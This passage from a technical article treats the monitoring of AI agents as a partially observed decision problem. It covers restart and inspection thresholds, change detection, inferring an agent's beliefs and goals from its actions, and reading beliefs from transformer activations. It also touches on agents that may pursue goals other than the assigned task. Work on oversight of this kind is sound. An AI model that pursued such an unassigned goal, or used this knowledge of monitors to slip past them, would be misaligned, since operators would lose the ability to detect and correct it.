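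Only three of the six plans are ever best. Below $b = 0.10$, the operator should continue for both steps whatever the check shows. Between 0.10 and 0.24, the operator should continue first, then restart if the check shows a failure. Above 0.24, the operator should restart immediately. This threshold is lower than with one step left because restarting also makes the following step more likely to go well.

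In the run pass, fail, fail, fail, the predicted belief is 0.313 after the first failure. With one step left, continuing is worth −0.56 and restarting −1, so the operator should let the agent finish. With the same evidence but two steps left, the best plan that begins by continuing is worth −0.79 and restarting is worth −0.25, so the operator should restart.

### Longer runs and the choice of costs

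With three steps left, the threshold falls to 0.213, and for very long runs it settles at about 0.215. A restarted agent has a predicted belief of 0.05, and a single failure raises that to 0.254, which is above the threshold. If the agent passes some checks before failing one, the failure raises the belief above 0.254. The best policy for a long run is therefore to restart after every failed check.

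The table compares this with more patient rules over a long run.

| Rule | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Restart after every failure | 0.42 |
| Restart after two failures in a row | 0.21 |
| Restart after three failures in a row | −0.09 |
| Never restart | −0.67 |

The alarm used earlier, which goes off at a belief of 0.9, takes roughly three failures in a row to trigger. With these costs, that alarm comes so late that the agent does more harm than good on average. A belief of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted belief of 0.815. With one step left, that would be the right threshold only if a restart cost about 3.1.

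Under the best policy, about two-thirds of the restarts interrupt an agent that was working reliably. Here, a mistaken restart does much less harm than a few more steps with a broken agent, so false alarms alone are a poor measure of the detector.

These results depend entirely on how bad each outcome is, which is hard to know. It can help to start from a choice and work out which values would justify it. In the ProbGuard experiments on household agents described earlier, halting the agent instead of warning it led to about 37 fewer completed tasks in every 100, and 11 or 12 fewer unsafe cases. An operator should therefore prefer halting only if one unsafe case is at least as bad as losing 3.3 completed tasks.

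The simple model also leaves out the agent's progress and problems with causes outside the agent, both of which would change when to restart. A restart late in a task usually discards more work than an early one, so its cost should grow with progress. If a required file is missing, a restart won't help. The policy will still restart the agent repeatedly, because in the model each restart returns the predicted belief to 0.05. The operator can limit the number of restarts or add a hidden state for problems that a restart doesn't fix.

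### Paying for an inspection

Suppose the operator can also pause the agent and pay a reviewer 0.5 to determine its state before the next step. If the reviewer is always right, the operator continues when the agent is reliable and restarts it when it is not. With one step left, the value is

$$(1-b) \times 1 + b \times (-1) - 0.5 = 0.5 - 2b$$

Inspecting is better than continuing when $b$ is above 0.17 and better than restarting when $b$ is below 0.75. Between these values, inspection is worthwhile because the operator is unsure enough for the result to change the decision. With two steps left, the range starts at 0.08 and still ends at 0.75.

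After the first failure in the example, inspection is the best choice with either one or two steps left. It raises the expected total from −0.56 to −0.13 with one step left and from −0.25 to 0.62 with two.

The middle range shrinks quickly if the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time in either state, inspection with one step left is best only for beliefs between 0.32 and 0.50. At 70 percent accuracy, inspection is never worth 0.5, because the operator would do at least as well by continuing or restarting without it.

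The three actions (continue, inspect and restart) may divide the beliefs into more than three ranges. Monahan reports a result by Ross for the two-state machine problem: when inspection is perfect and doing nothing gives no information, the best policy has at most four ranges, in the order do nothing, inspect, do nothing again, repair.

Convexity explains this pattern. The values of repairing and of a perfect inspection are each a straight line in the belief. The best value is convex and never lies below either line. If it touches one of them at two beliefs, it must match that line everywhere between them, so repair and inspection are each optimal over one unbroken range of beliefs. Doing nothing may lead to different plans later, so its value can have several linear pieces, and its range can have a gap where inspection is better.

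The value of an imperfect inspection also has several pieces, because the best response to the report depends on what the operator believed beforehand. The range of beliefs for which inspecting is best can then split into separate intervals too. In Monahan's own problem, a decision-maker can stop and take a reward of uncertain quality, pay for a test, or wait for the next reward. With an imperfect test, the best action can alternate between waiting and testing as the belief rises, changing five times before it ends at stopping. According to Monahan, Chelsea White eventually found conditions that restore a simple threshold policy in the machine problem under imperfect observation, but one of them is hard to interpret. An operator who wants three simple ranges for imperfect inspections should therefore compute the solution first and check how much worse the simplified policy performs.

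A policy can also set how often to inspect. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes a decision-maker who chooses the time until the next measurement and is penalized for each measurement, for false alarms and for delay. For some such problems, the best policy changes in only one direction as the belief rises, so finding it requires finding only a few thresholds. If an agent's checks are resource-intensive, such a policy might run the full test suite after every tenth step while the belief in U is low and after every step once it is high.

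### Shiryaev's problem

Albert Shiryaev studied a simpler decision problem in which the hidden state changes only once, at an unknown time. Monahan names Shiryaev and Dynkin as the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information about the state.

As Krishnamurthy sets it out, this is a POMDP with two states, before and after the change, and two actions, continue and announce the change. The change has the same probability at every step until it happens. Announcing it ends the process. The operator pays 1 for announcing it too early, and pays $d$ for each step of delay after it has happened. If $T$ is the time of the announcement and $\tau$ the time of the change, the expected cost is

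$$P(T < \tau) + d\, E[\max(0, T - \tau)]$$

The best policy is to announce the change as soon as the probability that it has happened reaches a fixed threshold. The convexity argument applies here too, because the value of announcing is linear in the belief. With more than two hidden states, the beliefs at which announcing is best still form a convex set.

Suppose an agent breaks down with probability 0.05 per step and never recovers. Let $b$ be the probability that it has already broken down. Announcing this now costs $1 - b$ on average. Waiting one step and then announcing it costs $db + 0.95(1-b)$. Waiting is therefore better whenever

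$$\frac{b}{1-b} < \frac{0.05}{d}$$

If a false alarm is as bad as 100 steps of delay, $d$ is 0.01 and the threshold must be at least 0.83. The exact threshold may be higher, because waiting also brings another observation. A threshold of 0.83 is far above the thresholds for restarting in the running example, where a mistaken restart did little harm and each unreliable step did a lot.

The operator can instead set a limit $\zeta$ on the probability of a false alarm. Under Shiryaev's rule, the alarm sounds only when the belief that the change has happened is at least $1 - \zeta$, so the probability that it sounds too early is at most $\zeta$. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes how, as $\zeta$ approaches zero, this rule achieves the shortest average delay within the limit. Unlike the CUSUM, the rule needs a prior distribution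 for the time of the change.

The same paper considers a controller whose actions affect how quickly a change shows. The more evidence of the change a policy's observations provide per step, on average, the shorter the delay in detecting it. The policy with the highest reward may not reveal a change soonest. An agent that does only easy tasks may collect steady reward while its checks reveal little about its condition, so it can be worth occasionally giving it a harder task to learn more.

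When each observation carries a penalty, the monitor can use a second threshold to decide when to observe. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) proposes skipping observations while the probability that a change has occurred is below a lower threshold, taking them once it passes that threshold, and raising the alarm at an upper one. This probability rises even without observations, since a change could have happened at any step, so the monitor eventually starts observing again. The policy was optimal for most of the parameters tried in the paper. In the exceptions, a change was very likely at each step and the best policy took almost no observations. With a change probability of 0.7 per step, for example, the best policy had three thresholds.

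### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

The number of linear pieces can grow very fast. With $m$ actions, $k$ observations and $K$ pieces for the remaining steps, adding one more step produces up to $mK^k$ candidates. Two actions and two observations give 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 candidates for one to four steps. With two actions and 200 observation symbols, such as the combinations of tool, result and retry flag described earlier, two pieces produce about $3 \times 10^{60}$ candidates after one more step.

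Most candidates are useless, and an algorithm can discard them as it goes. In the running example, two pieces remain with one step left, three with two steps left, and five with three steps left. Monahan gives a linear program that tests whether a candidate beats all the others at some belief.

Smallwood and Sondik's algorithm tries to avoid creating useless candidates. Arabneydi (2012), in *Optimal Control of Partiality Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, explains that the algorithm picks a belief, finds the best piece there, and uses linear programming to find the boundaries of the region where that piece stays best. It then crosses each boundary to a neighboring piece and repeats the process until it has covered every belief. The original algorithm contained an error, which *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) fixed nearly two decades later.

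Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon, so no program can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value.

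Discounting makes approximate answers possible, because distant rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards no larger than 4 in size, everything after step $n$ is worth at most $80 \times 0.95^n$. About 130 steps bring this below 0.1. Monahan doubted that this approach was practical, since the number of pieces could exceed the storage of any computer of the time.

Point-based methods limit the number of pieces directly. Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced a well-known version in 2003. The program selects a set of beliefs, preferably ones that could occur, and in each round keeps only the best piece for each belief, so there are never more pieces than selected beliefs. Each piece is still the value of a plan the operator could follow, so the result is never higher than what the operator can achieve.

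Suppose a point-based program uses only the beliefs 0.05 and 0.30 in the running example. With two steps left, it keeps the plans worth $1.75 - 9.25b$ and $-0.25$ but loses the plan that continues and restarts after a failure, so it puts the threshold at 0.216 instead of 0.241. Recovering the missing plan takes two more points. One, such as 0.50, must lie above 0.40 so that the program keeps the restart option when one step is left. The other, such as 0.15, must lie between 0.10 and 0.24, where the missing plan is best with two steps left. With all four points, the program finds the exact answer.

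Platzman's approach, which Monahan also describes, limits the decision-maker's memory to recent actions and observations. In the running example, this limit does not worsen results over a long run, because "restart after every failure" requires remembering only the last check.

The computation is manageable for a monitor with two hidden states, because the belief is one number and a program can evaluate the recursion on a fine grid between 0 and 1. One algorithm from the 1970s took 110 seconds to solve a two-state, two-action replacement problem, but a modern computer needs a tiny fraction of a second. The computation becomes difficult again when the modeler adds states for several kinds of failure, task stages and levels of progress. A grid with a spacing of 0.05 has 21 points for two states, 10,626 for five and about 10 million for ten. Krishnamurthy finds conditions under which the best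 policy must be a threshold, so that an operator can search for the threshold directly, for example by simulation, without solving for the value at every belief.

### Recent formulations of agent risk

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes treating the risk of an AI agent as a POMDP. The agent forms beliefs about a hidden state of its environment and loses money or causes harm when it acts on them. Because nobody can write down emission probabilities for evidence such as emails and documents, a language model reads the evidence and gives a probability $\lambda(s)$ for each state. A filter then combines these probabilities with the predicted belief $p(s)$:

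$$q(s) = \frac{\lambda(s)^{\eta}\, p(s)}{\sum_j \lambda(j)^{\eta}\, p(j)}$$

The exponent $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the filter gives to the language model's probabilities. At 0 they have no effect, and at 1 the filter uses them unchanged. A lower exponent would also help when successive observations in a log repeat the same evidence. With $\eta = 0.5$, a failure in the running example would multiply the odds of U by 2.4 instead of 6.

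The formula treats the language model's answer as a likelihood, although the answer gives the probability of each state. If the model has already taken base rates into account, the filter counts them twice. Suppose the evidence is uninformative and both the language model and the predicted belief put the probability of U at 0.05. With $\eta = 1$, the new belief falls to 0.003 when it should stay at 0.05. Dividing the language model's probabilities by the base rates it used would correct this, but those base rates are unknown.

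Dixon tested the filter on financial markets, not agent logs. A language model judged which of four market conditions, from "risk-on" to "crisis", best fit daily data from 2021 to 2025, and the filter's resulting beliefs determined a portfolio's exposure to the stock market. The portfolio returned 4.4 percent a year with a volatility of 10.7 percent. Dixon presents this as a measure of the consequences of acting on uncertain beliefs, not as a successful investment strategy. The exposure for each market condition was fixed in advance, so the test did not involve solving a POMDP for the best action. The language model may also have learned about some of those years in training, which would make its judgments more accurate than they could have been at the time.

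The proposed risk score is the product of three factors: the uncertainty of the belief, a term that grows with the size of the latest change in belief, and a measure of recent large losses. The uncertainty factor is zero when the belief is certain, so the score is zero even when the operator is sure that the agent is broken. In the running example, the uncertainty factor, scaled from 0 to 1, is 1 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.38 at 0.925. The score could therefore help an operator decide when to inspect, but an operator who used it to decide when to stop would become less likely to act as evidence of a breakdown grew.

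Dixon also suggests reducing the score in proportion to how well safeguards work. In an invented example, human approval cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, so the remaining risk is 20 percent of the original. This part is only a proposal. Comparing counts from before and after would overstate the safeguard's effect if something else, such as easier tasks or a better language model, also reduced unauthorized actions.

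## Inferring what the agent itself believes

An agent that is working normally can still fail because it is acting on a false belief. Describing this case requires a POMDP of the agent's decision problem instead of the operator's. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, so it forms a belief about them and chooses actions that serve its goal. The operator sees the actions and tries to infer the belief and goal behind them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this kind of reasoning as a model of how people understand one another.

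Let $G$ be the agent's goal and $\mu_t$ its belief at step $t$. The observer assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks the best action:

$$\pi(a \mid \mu, G) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_G(\mu, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_G(\mu, a')}}$$

Here $Q_G(\mu, a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then continues as well as possible. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and a large $\beta$ makes mistakes rare. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal and starting belief:

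$$P(G, \mu_1 \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(G, \mu_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid \mu_t, G)$$

The observer can compute the later beliefs from $\mu_1$ by applying the POMDP belief update to what the agent could see at each step. If the observer isn't sure what the agent saw, it has to sum over the possibilities.

### An agent at an empty shelf

Suppose a robot is told to fetch a parcel from shelf A. Instead, it walks to shelf B, which is beside a charging point and which the operator knows is empty. The robot may falsely believe that the parcel is on B, or it may have the unexpected goal of charging its battery. It may also have taken a wrong turn.

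Before the robot moves, the operator gives the charging goal a probability of 0.05. Whatever its goal, the robot believes with probability 0.10 that the parcel is on shelf B, and otherwise believes the parcel is on A. It takes the best action with probability 0.95 at each of three decisions: when it sets off, at the halfway point, and once it can see that B is empty.

| Explanation | At the start | Sets off towards B | Walks all the way | Then goes to A | Then stays at B |
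|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the parcel, took a wrong turn | 0.855 | 0.237 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Fetching the parcel, believes it is on B | 0.095 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.950 | 0.091 |
| Going to charge | 0.050 | 0.263 | 0.339 | 0.026 | 0.907 |

The walk to the shelf nearly rules out a wrong turn, because the robot could have corrected one halfway. A false belief and an unexpected goal both lead to shelf B, but the robot's next move distinguishes them, because seeing the empty shelf corrects the false belief and leaves the charging goal unchanged. The operator could also repeat the task after showing the robot the parcel on A. If it still walks to B, a false belief is no longer a good explanation.

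These probabilities cover only the explanations on the list. If someone had told the robot to check that shelf B was empty, the calculation would still divide all the probability among the three listed explanations.

The list of possible beliefs can also become very long. Ten objects that could each be in five places have about 9.8 million arrangements. *MMToM-QA* (2024), which uses a POMDP to answer questions about an agent's goals and beliefs, treats the belief about each object's location separately. This approach would need only 50 probabilities for the ten objects, but it cannot represent a belief such as "the key is in the same place as the lock".

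### Agreement with human observers

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way. In its main example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. People infer that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find a Mexican truck there.

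In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When the space behind the building was empty, neither the model nor the participants could tell which of the two missing trucks the student had hoped for. A search that finds nothing likewise reveals less about what an agent was looking for than one that finds the wrong item.

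A simple rule based on the direction of movement predicted the belief ratings (0.77) about as well as the full model did, but it did worse on desires (0.62). In the second experiment, 176 participants saw only a person's path and had to infer where three hidden food carts stood. The full model's correlation with their judgments was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

Both experiments measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. The figures on the screen were animations, so they had no beliefs to get right or wrong. Baker and colleagues also point out that people may assume rational planning where there is none. An operator reading an agent's log could make the same mistake.

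### When the agent misunderstands how its task works

The robot held one false belief, which it could correct by looking. An agent may instead be wrong about how its surroundings behave, and then it will keep making the same kind of mistake. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, infer such misunderstandings by a method called inverse rational control. They assume that the agent acts optimally given its own understanding of the task, and find the internal model and reward function that make the observed behavior most probable. The earlier *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) explains that related methods usually infer either the agent's rewards or its model and assume that the other is known. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to continuous tasks in which the observer can record the state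 of the surroundings and the agent's actions, but not its beliefs.

Suppose a coding agent runs its tests after every third edit. It assumes that each edit breaks something with probability $\theta$, so after $k$ edits it puts the chance of a breakage at $1-(1-\theta)^k$. If it runs the tests as soon as this chance exceeds 30 percent, $\theta$ must lie between about 0.11 and 0.16. If edits in fact break something only 2 percent of the time, the agent overestimates the probability by more than a factor of five.

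But an agent with the correct value of 0.02 would behave the same way if its threshold for running the tests were 5 percent, since its estimate would be 4.0 percent after two edits and 5.9 percent after three. We can't tell from the log whether the agent overestimates the risk or is simply less willing to accept it. Telling the agent the true rate would help, because an agent with a threshold of 30 percent should then wait for 18 edits, while one that already knew the rate should still run the tests after three.

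Wu and colleagues also look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity. Pitkow, one of the researchers, describes a test on an artificial neural network trained to forage. They inferred the network's beliefs from its behavior and then recovered the activity that implemented them. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, he says that for a match, the modeled thoughts and their representations in the brain should change in parallel.

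### Goals and planning errors

The shelf example relied on the assumption that the robot usually acts in its own interest. Without that assumption, the robot might be staying beside the empty shelf because its goal is to fetch the parcel but it plans badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which states the agent's goal, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$.

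For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. So even an observer who could predict everything the agent will ever do could not rule out any reward function.

One might hope to settle the matter by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

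- The agent has no goal and follows a fixed policy.
- Its goal is to do exactly what it does, and it plans perfectly.
- Its goal is to avoid doing what it does, and it always picks the worst action.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly equal length, in which the goal and the planner are both reversed. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The argument also depends on a conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that an acceptable explanation has to specify many human biases in detail.

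Researchers have mostly responded by restricting the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences along with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method starts from a planner that is usually right and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this approach. They claim that such assumptions must come from outside the observed behavior, and that people can judge one another's goals only because they already share some of these assumptions.

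The operator of an AI agent knows what task the agent was given, which is evidence about its goal beyond its behavior. But an operator who is worried that the agent has a different goal can't assume it has the assigned one. A detector that only predicts the agent's next action can ignore the ambiguity between a false belief and a different goal, because every compatible explanation predicts the same actions. The ambiguity matters when the operator has to respond, because new information may correct a false belief but won't correct an unwanted goal, and may help the agent pursue it.

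### Belief states inside a transformer

An operator with access to an AI agent's neural network can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) searched the activations for beliefs of the kind an HMM filter computes. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from known HMMs. The networks received only the symbols, but the researchers could use the HMMs to compute the correct belief after every sequence.

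They then used linear regression to predict this belief from 64 activation values. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of the HMMs the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. The regression recovered this pattern from the activations. When fitted to only 20 percent of the data, it still recovered the pattern on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not simply imposed it.

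Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict the next symbol represents more than the probabilities of that symbol. They used a process that produces two random bits followed by a third that indicates whether they differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about the process's hidden state, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief, which was spread over several layers.

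The HMMs had only three to five states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the beliefs that the regression found. They mention later work that found the same patterns in recurrent networks. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing the belief linearly, so a network can predict well without having a belief that this method would detect.

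### Which algorithm pretrained models use

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models instead of purpose-built networks in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave sequences from 75 HMMs to 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without training them further. As the sequences lengthened, up to 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of a filter given the HMM's true parameters.

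The researchers compared these predictions with those of several known algorithms. They could rule out Baum–Welch, which did much better than the models on short sequences, but no other algorithm matched the models in every case. Similar predictions are weak evidence of a similar method. In the running example, a predictor that uses the example's model and the four checks, but no information about how the run began, would give the next check a 53 percent chance of failing, almost the same as the filter's 52 percent.

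Dai and colleagues therefore looked inside one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B. They could read the correct belief from its activations, and the fractal pattern appeared again. They then replaced activations with those from a different sequence to see whether the model's prediction would change to match. When the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, replacing activations in the first few layers did not produce this change, although the belief was already readable there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable, but replacing activations never changed the prediction to match. In these cases, the rest of the network did not use the belief from the activations that were replaced.

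The representation that best controlled Qwen's predictions was a weighted combination of the last few symbols, with weights learned from earlier in the sequence. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the filter with a limited window, even where a longer memory would predict better. If this also holds for agents, an agent's internal belief may differ from the ideal one because the decisive evidence came too long ago. The study used only artificial sequences with small alphabets, so its application to agents remains to be tested.

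### A switching model of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, studied models as they reasoned in ordinary language. They recorded the final-layer activations $h_t$ after each sentence and fitted a switching linear dynamical system. Like an HMM, it has a hidden regime $Z_t$ that follows a Markov chain. But each observation also depends on the one before:

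$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{Z_t} V^{\top} h_t + b_{Z_t}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the activations to 40 dimensions, $M$ and $b$ describe how they tend to change in each regime, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The data came from eight models and about 40,000 pairs of successive sentences. With four regimes, the system explained about 68 percent of the variance in the next activations on new text, compared with 51 percent for a single linear model. Carson and Reisizadeh label the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down or getting stuck in a loop, but these labels are their interpretation of a statistical fit.

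They also tried to predict when a model would come to accept misinformation. They inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and collected about 3,000 runs of roughly 50 sentences. At each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true, and turned the probabilities of its answers into a score between 0 and 1. Most runs stayed near 0 or jumped close to 1, so the researchers used factual, uncertain and misinformed regimes. The misleading prompts sharply raised the probability of moving into the misinformed regime.

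The fitted system was 88 percent accurate for Llama and 85 percent accurate for Gemma at predicting whether a run would end above 0.5. The size of its advantage over simpler methods is unclear, because the paper gives their accuracy as 62 to 78 percent in the text but 52 to 68 percent in its table. The score is also based on the model's answers to a question, so it would miss a belief that affected the model's reasoning but not its answers.

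### Comparing an internal belief with an expected one

Before a deployed agent deletes a folder, the operator may want to know whether the agent believes a backup exists. The operator first needs an expected belief. Shai and colleagues could compute one exactly because they had written the HMM, but nobody has such a model of a company's files and messages. The best substitute is to choose a narrow statement with clear evidence, such as a successful backup command in the log, and to keep a complete record of what the agent has read.

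The operator must also show that the reading from the activations follows the agent's evidence rather than the facts themselves. One test is to remove the backup without the agent's knowledge. The reading should stay high until the agent discovers the change, and then fall. The same should happen on tasks and wordings that were not used to fit the reading.

A reading that passes could still be a by-product, as in OLMo. If it is not, changing the activations towards "no backup" should make the agent look for a backup before it deletes anything, without affecting unrelated actions. The operator would have to repeat these tests for each new model. When Carson and Reisizadeh applied a system fitted on Llama-2-70B to Mistral-7B, the explained variance on the same set of mathematics problems fell from 73 to 48 percent.

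Even if the mismatch is reliable, the agent may be right, because it may have read a message about the backup that is missing from the operator's record. The operator should therefore check the evidence for each belief before overruling the agent.

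## What tests on language-model agents have found

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have tested an HMM alarm on agents that use tools, although a recent preprint could have escaped notice. Two studies from the summer of 2026 each cover part of the problem. One fits an HMM to the right and wrong answers of two language models but does not use it to raise alarms. The other tests alarms on agents, but its model has no hidden state.

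### An HMM fitted to long conversations

In July 2026, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues published *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They measure reliability as the probability that the next $n$ tasks all succeed. If $\theta_s$ is the probability of success in state $s$, this probability follows a simple recursion:

$$R_s(1) = \theta_s, \qquad R_s(n) = \theta_s \sum_{s'} a_{ss'}\, R_{s'}(n-1)$$

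In the running example, an agent whose starting state is drawn from its long-run shares of R and U passes four checks in a row with probability 0.41. If the checks were independent with the same overall pass rate of 73 percent, that probability would be 0.29. Successes cluster, as failures do, so assuming independence gives the wrong probability for a series of tasks even when the pass rate for a single task is right.

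The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on two reasoning benchmarks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (multiple-choice reading comprehension), and two coding benchmarks, DS-1000 (data science tasks) and MBPP (Python problems). Each model worked through the reasoning tasks in one continuous conversation and the coding tasks in another, with all its earlier questions and answers still in context. A program marked each answer right or wrong, producing four sequences of results, one for each model and domain.

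To choose the number of hidden states, the researchers fitted models to the first 70 percent of each sequence and scored their predictions on the rest. They settled on three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding, and one state for the other two sequences. These are the fitted states for Claude's reasoning, with average spell lengths calculated from the probabilities of staying:

| State | Success rate | Probability of staying | Average spell |
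|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 tasks |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 tasks |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 tasks |

If these states were real, a belief alarm would work well. For a session known to be in state 1, three wrong answers in a row would raise the belief in state 2 to 0.94. But the researchers did not test whether Claude keeps failing after a run of wrong answers like this.

The fitted model would also need changes before anyone could use it as a monitor. It gives each state a probability of one third at the start of a new session, which implies only a 59 percent chance that Claude answers the first question correctly. In a long session, its transition probabilities imply a success rate of about 69 percent. The same study reports 89.3 percent reliability on Claude's next reasoning task, which can be consistent with these lower figures because it is a forecast that depends on the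 state in which the session ended. An operator monitoring short runs would still have to estimate the starting probabilities instead of fixing them.

The study's 95 percent interval around 0.893 is 0.218 wide, much wider than the interval from a model that treats answers as independent. The main conclusion of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is that ignoring dependence between answers may make reliability estimates overconfident.

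### Whether the data support three states

The predictive log scores give only weak support for the extra states. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| States | Claude, reasoning | Claude, coding | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −72.43 | −21.54 | −70.20 | −25.63 |
| 2 | −72.23 | −23.12 | −70.37 | −25.40 |
| 3 | −72.22 | −23.05 | −70.38 | −25.36 |
| 4 | −72.21 | −22.95 | −70.37 | −25.34 |

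For Claude's reasoning, the three-state model scores 0.21 higher than the one-state model, which means it gives the later answers 1.24 times the probability. A single answer could account for the whole gain if the three-state model gave it a probability of 0.50 and the one-state model gave it 0.40. For GPT-5.2's coding, the three-state model scores 0.27 higher. The one-state model scores best on the other two sequences, and it beats the three-state model by 1.5 for Claude's coding. Over all four sequences combined, the one-state models score 1.2 higher than the three-state models.

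The researchers also generated two artificial datasets, one from an HMM with persistent states and one from an independent process. They fitted a three-state HMM and an independent model to each.

| Artificial data | Fitted model | Error in the estimate | Width of interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent states | HMM | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.7 |
| Persistent states | Independent | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.7 |
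| Independent | HMM | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.2 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.9 |

The HMM improved the log score by 21, or 2.8 percent, on data with persistent states, and by 0.3 percent on Claude's reasoning. The method can therefore detect strong dependence, but it found little in Claude's answers.

The HMM's interval is almost as wide for independent data as for dependent data, so a wide interval is not evidence of dependence. The check also doesn't show that the independent model is overconfident. Even on the dependent data, that model's error was less than half the width of its interval, so the interval probably contained the true value. To show overconfidence, the researchers would have to generate many data sets and count how often the interval misses the true value.

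Shuffling the answers also suggests that dependence between tasks did not cause the wide interval for Claude's reasoning. A random order removes any effect of earlier tasks on later ones, so shuffling should have narrowed the interval if dependence were the cause. Instead, the width rose slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228, though shuffling in blocks reduced it to 0.205. The more likely cause is the use of three states, which the researchers kept for every shuffled sequence. A more informative test would shuffle the sequence many times and count how often chance alone lets a three-state model beat a one-state model by at least 0.21.

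Any remaining clustering could also come from the tasks. In the excerpt the researchers print from GPT-5.2's coding session, the second and third tasks both ask about connected regions in an image. Giving the model the same tasks in the same order, each in a new conversation, would show whether the earlier answers matter, but the study did not do this.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence of how context builds up in real use. They describe the states as statistical constructs, not as states inside the language model, and don't claim that there are truly three of them.

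### Learning an automaton from agent logs

The second study, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026), uses real agent logs from twelve public datasets that include coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. Four of the seven authors list Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, as their affiliation. The company also supplied the computing resources, and the paper declares no competing interests.

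The method first turns each message in a log into an activity, such as a tool name or message type. It then builds a tree of all the observed sequences, in which each branch is a different history, and merges all points that follow the same activity. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, for example, the two searches become one state, with one transition to "edit" and another to "execute". Finally, the method drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

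The result is a finite automaton, a map of states and permitted moves, with one state per activity plus a starting state. The twelve automata have between 7 and 43 states. Adding probabilities estimated from counts makes the automaton an ordinary Markov chain on visible activities, like those described earlier for logs that already record the condition. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions match those of a model that uses only the previous activity, to within 0.0009 bits.

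Unlike an HMM filter, the automaton keeps no information from before the last activity. If the only activities are "read", "edit" and "run", it is in the same state after each of the two edits in the earlier log of the agent repairing a program.

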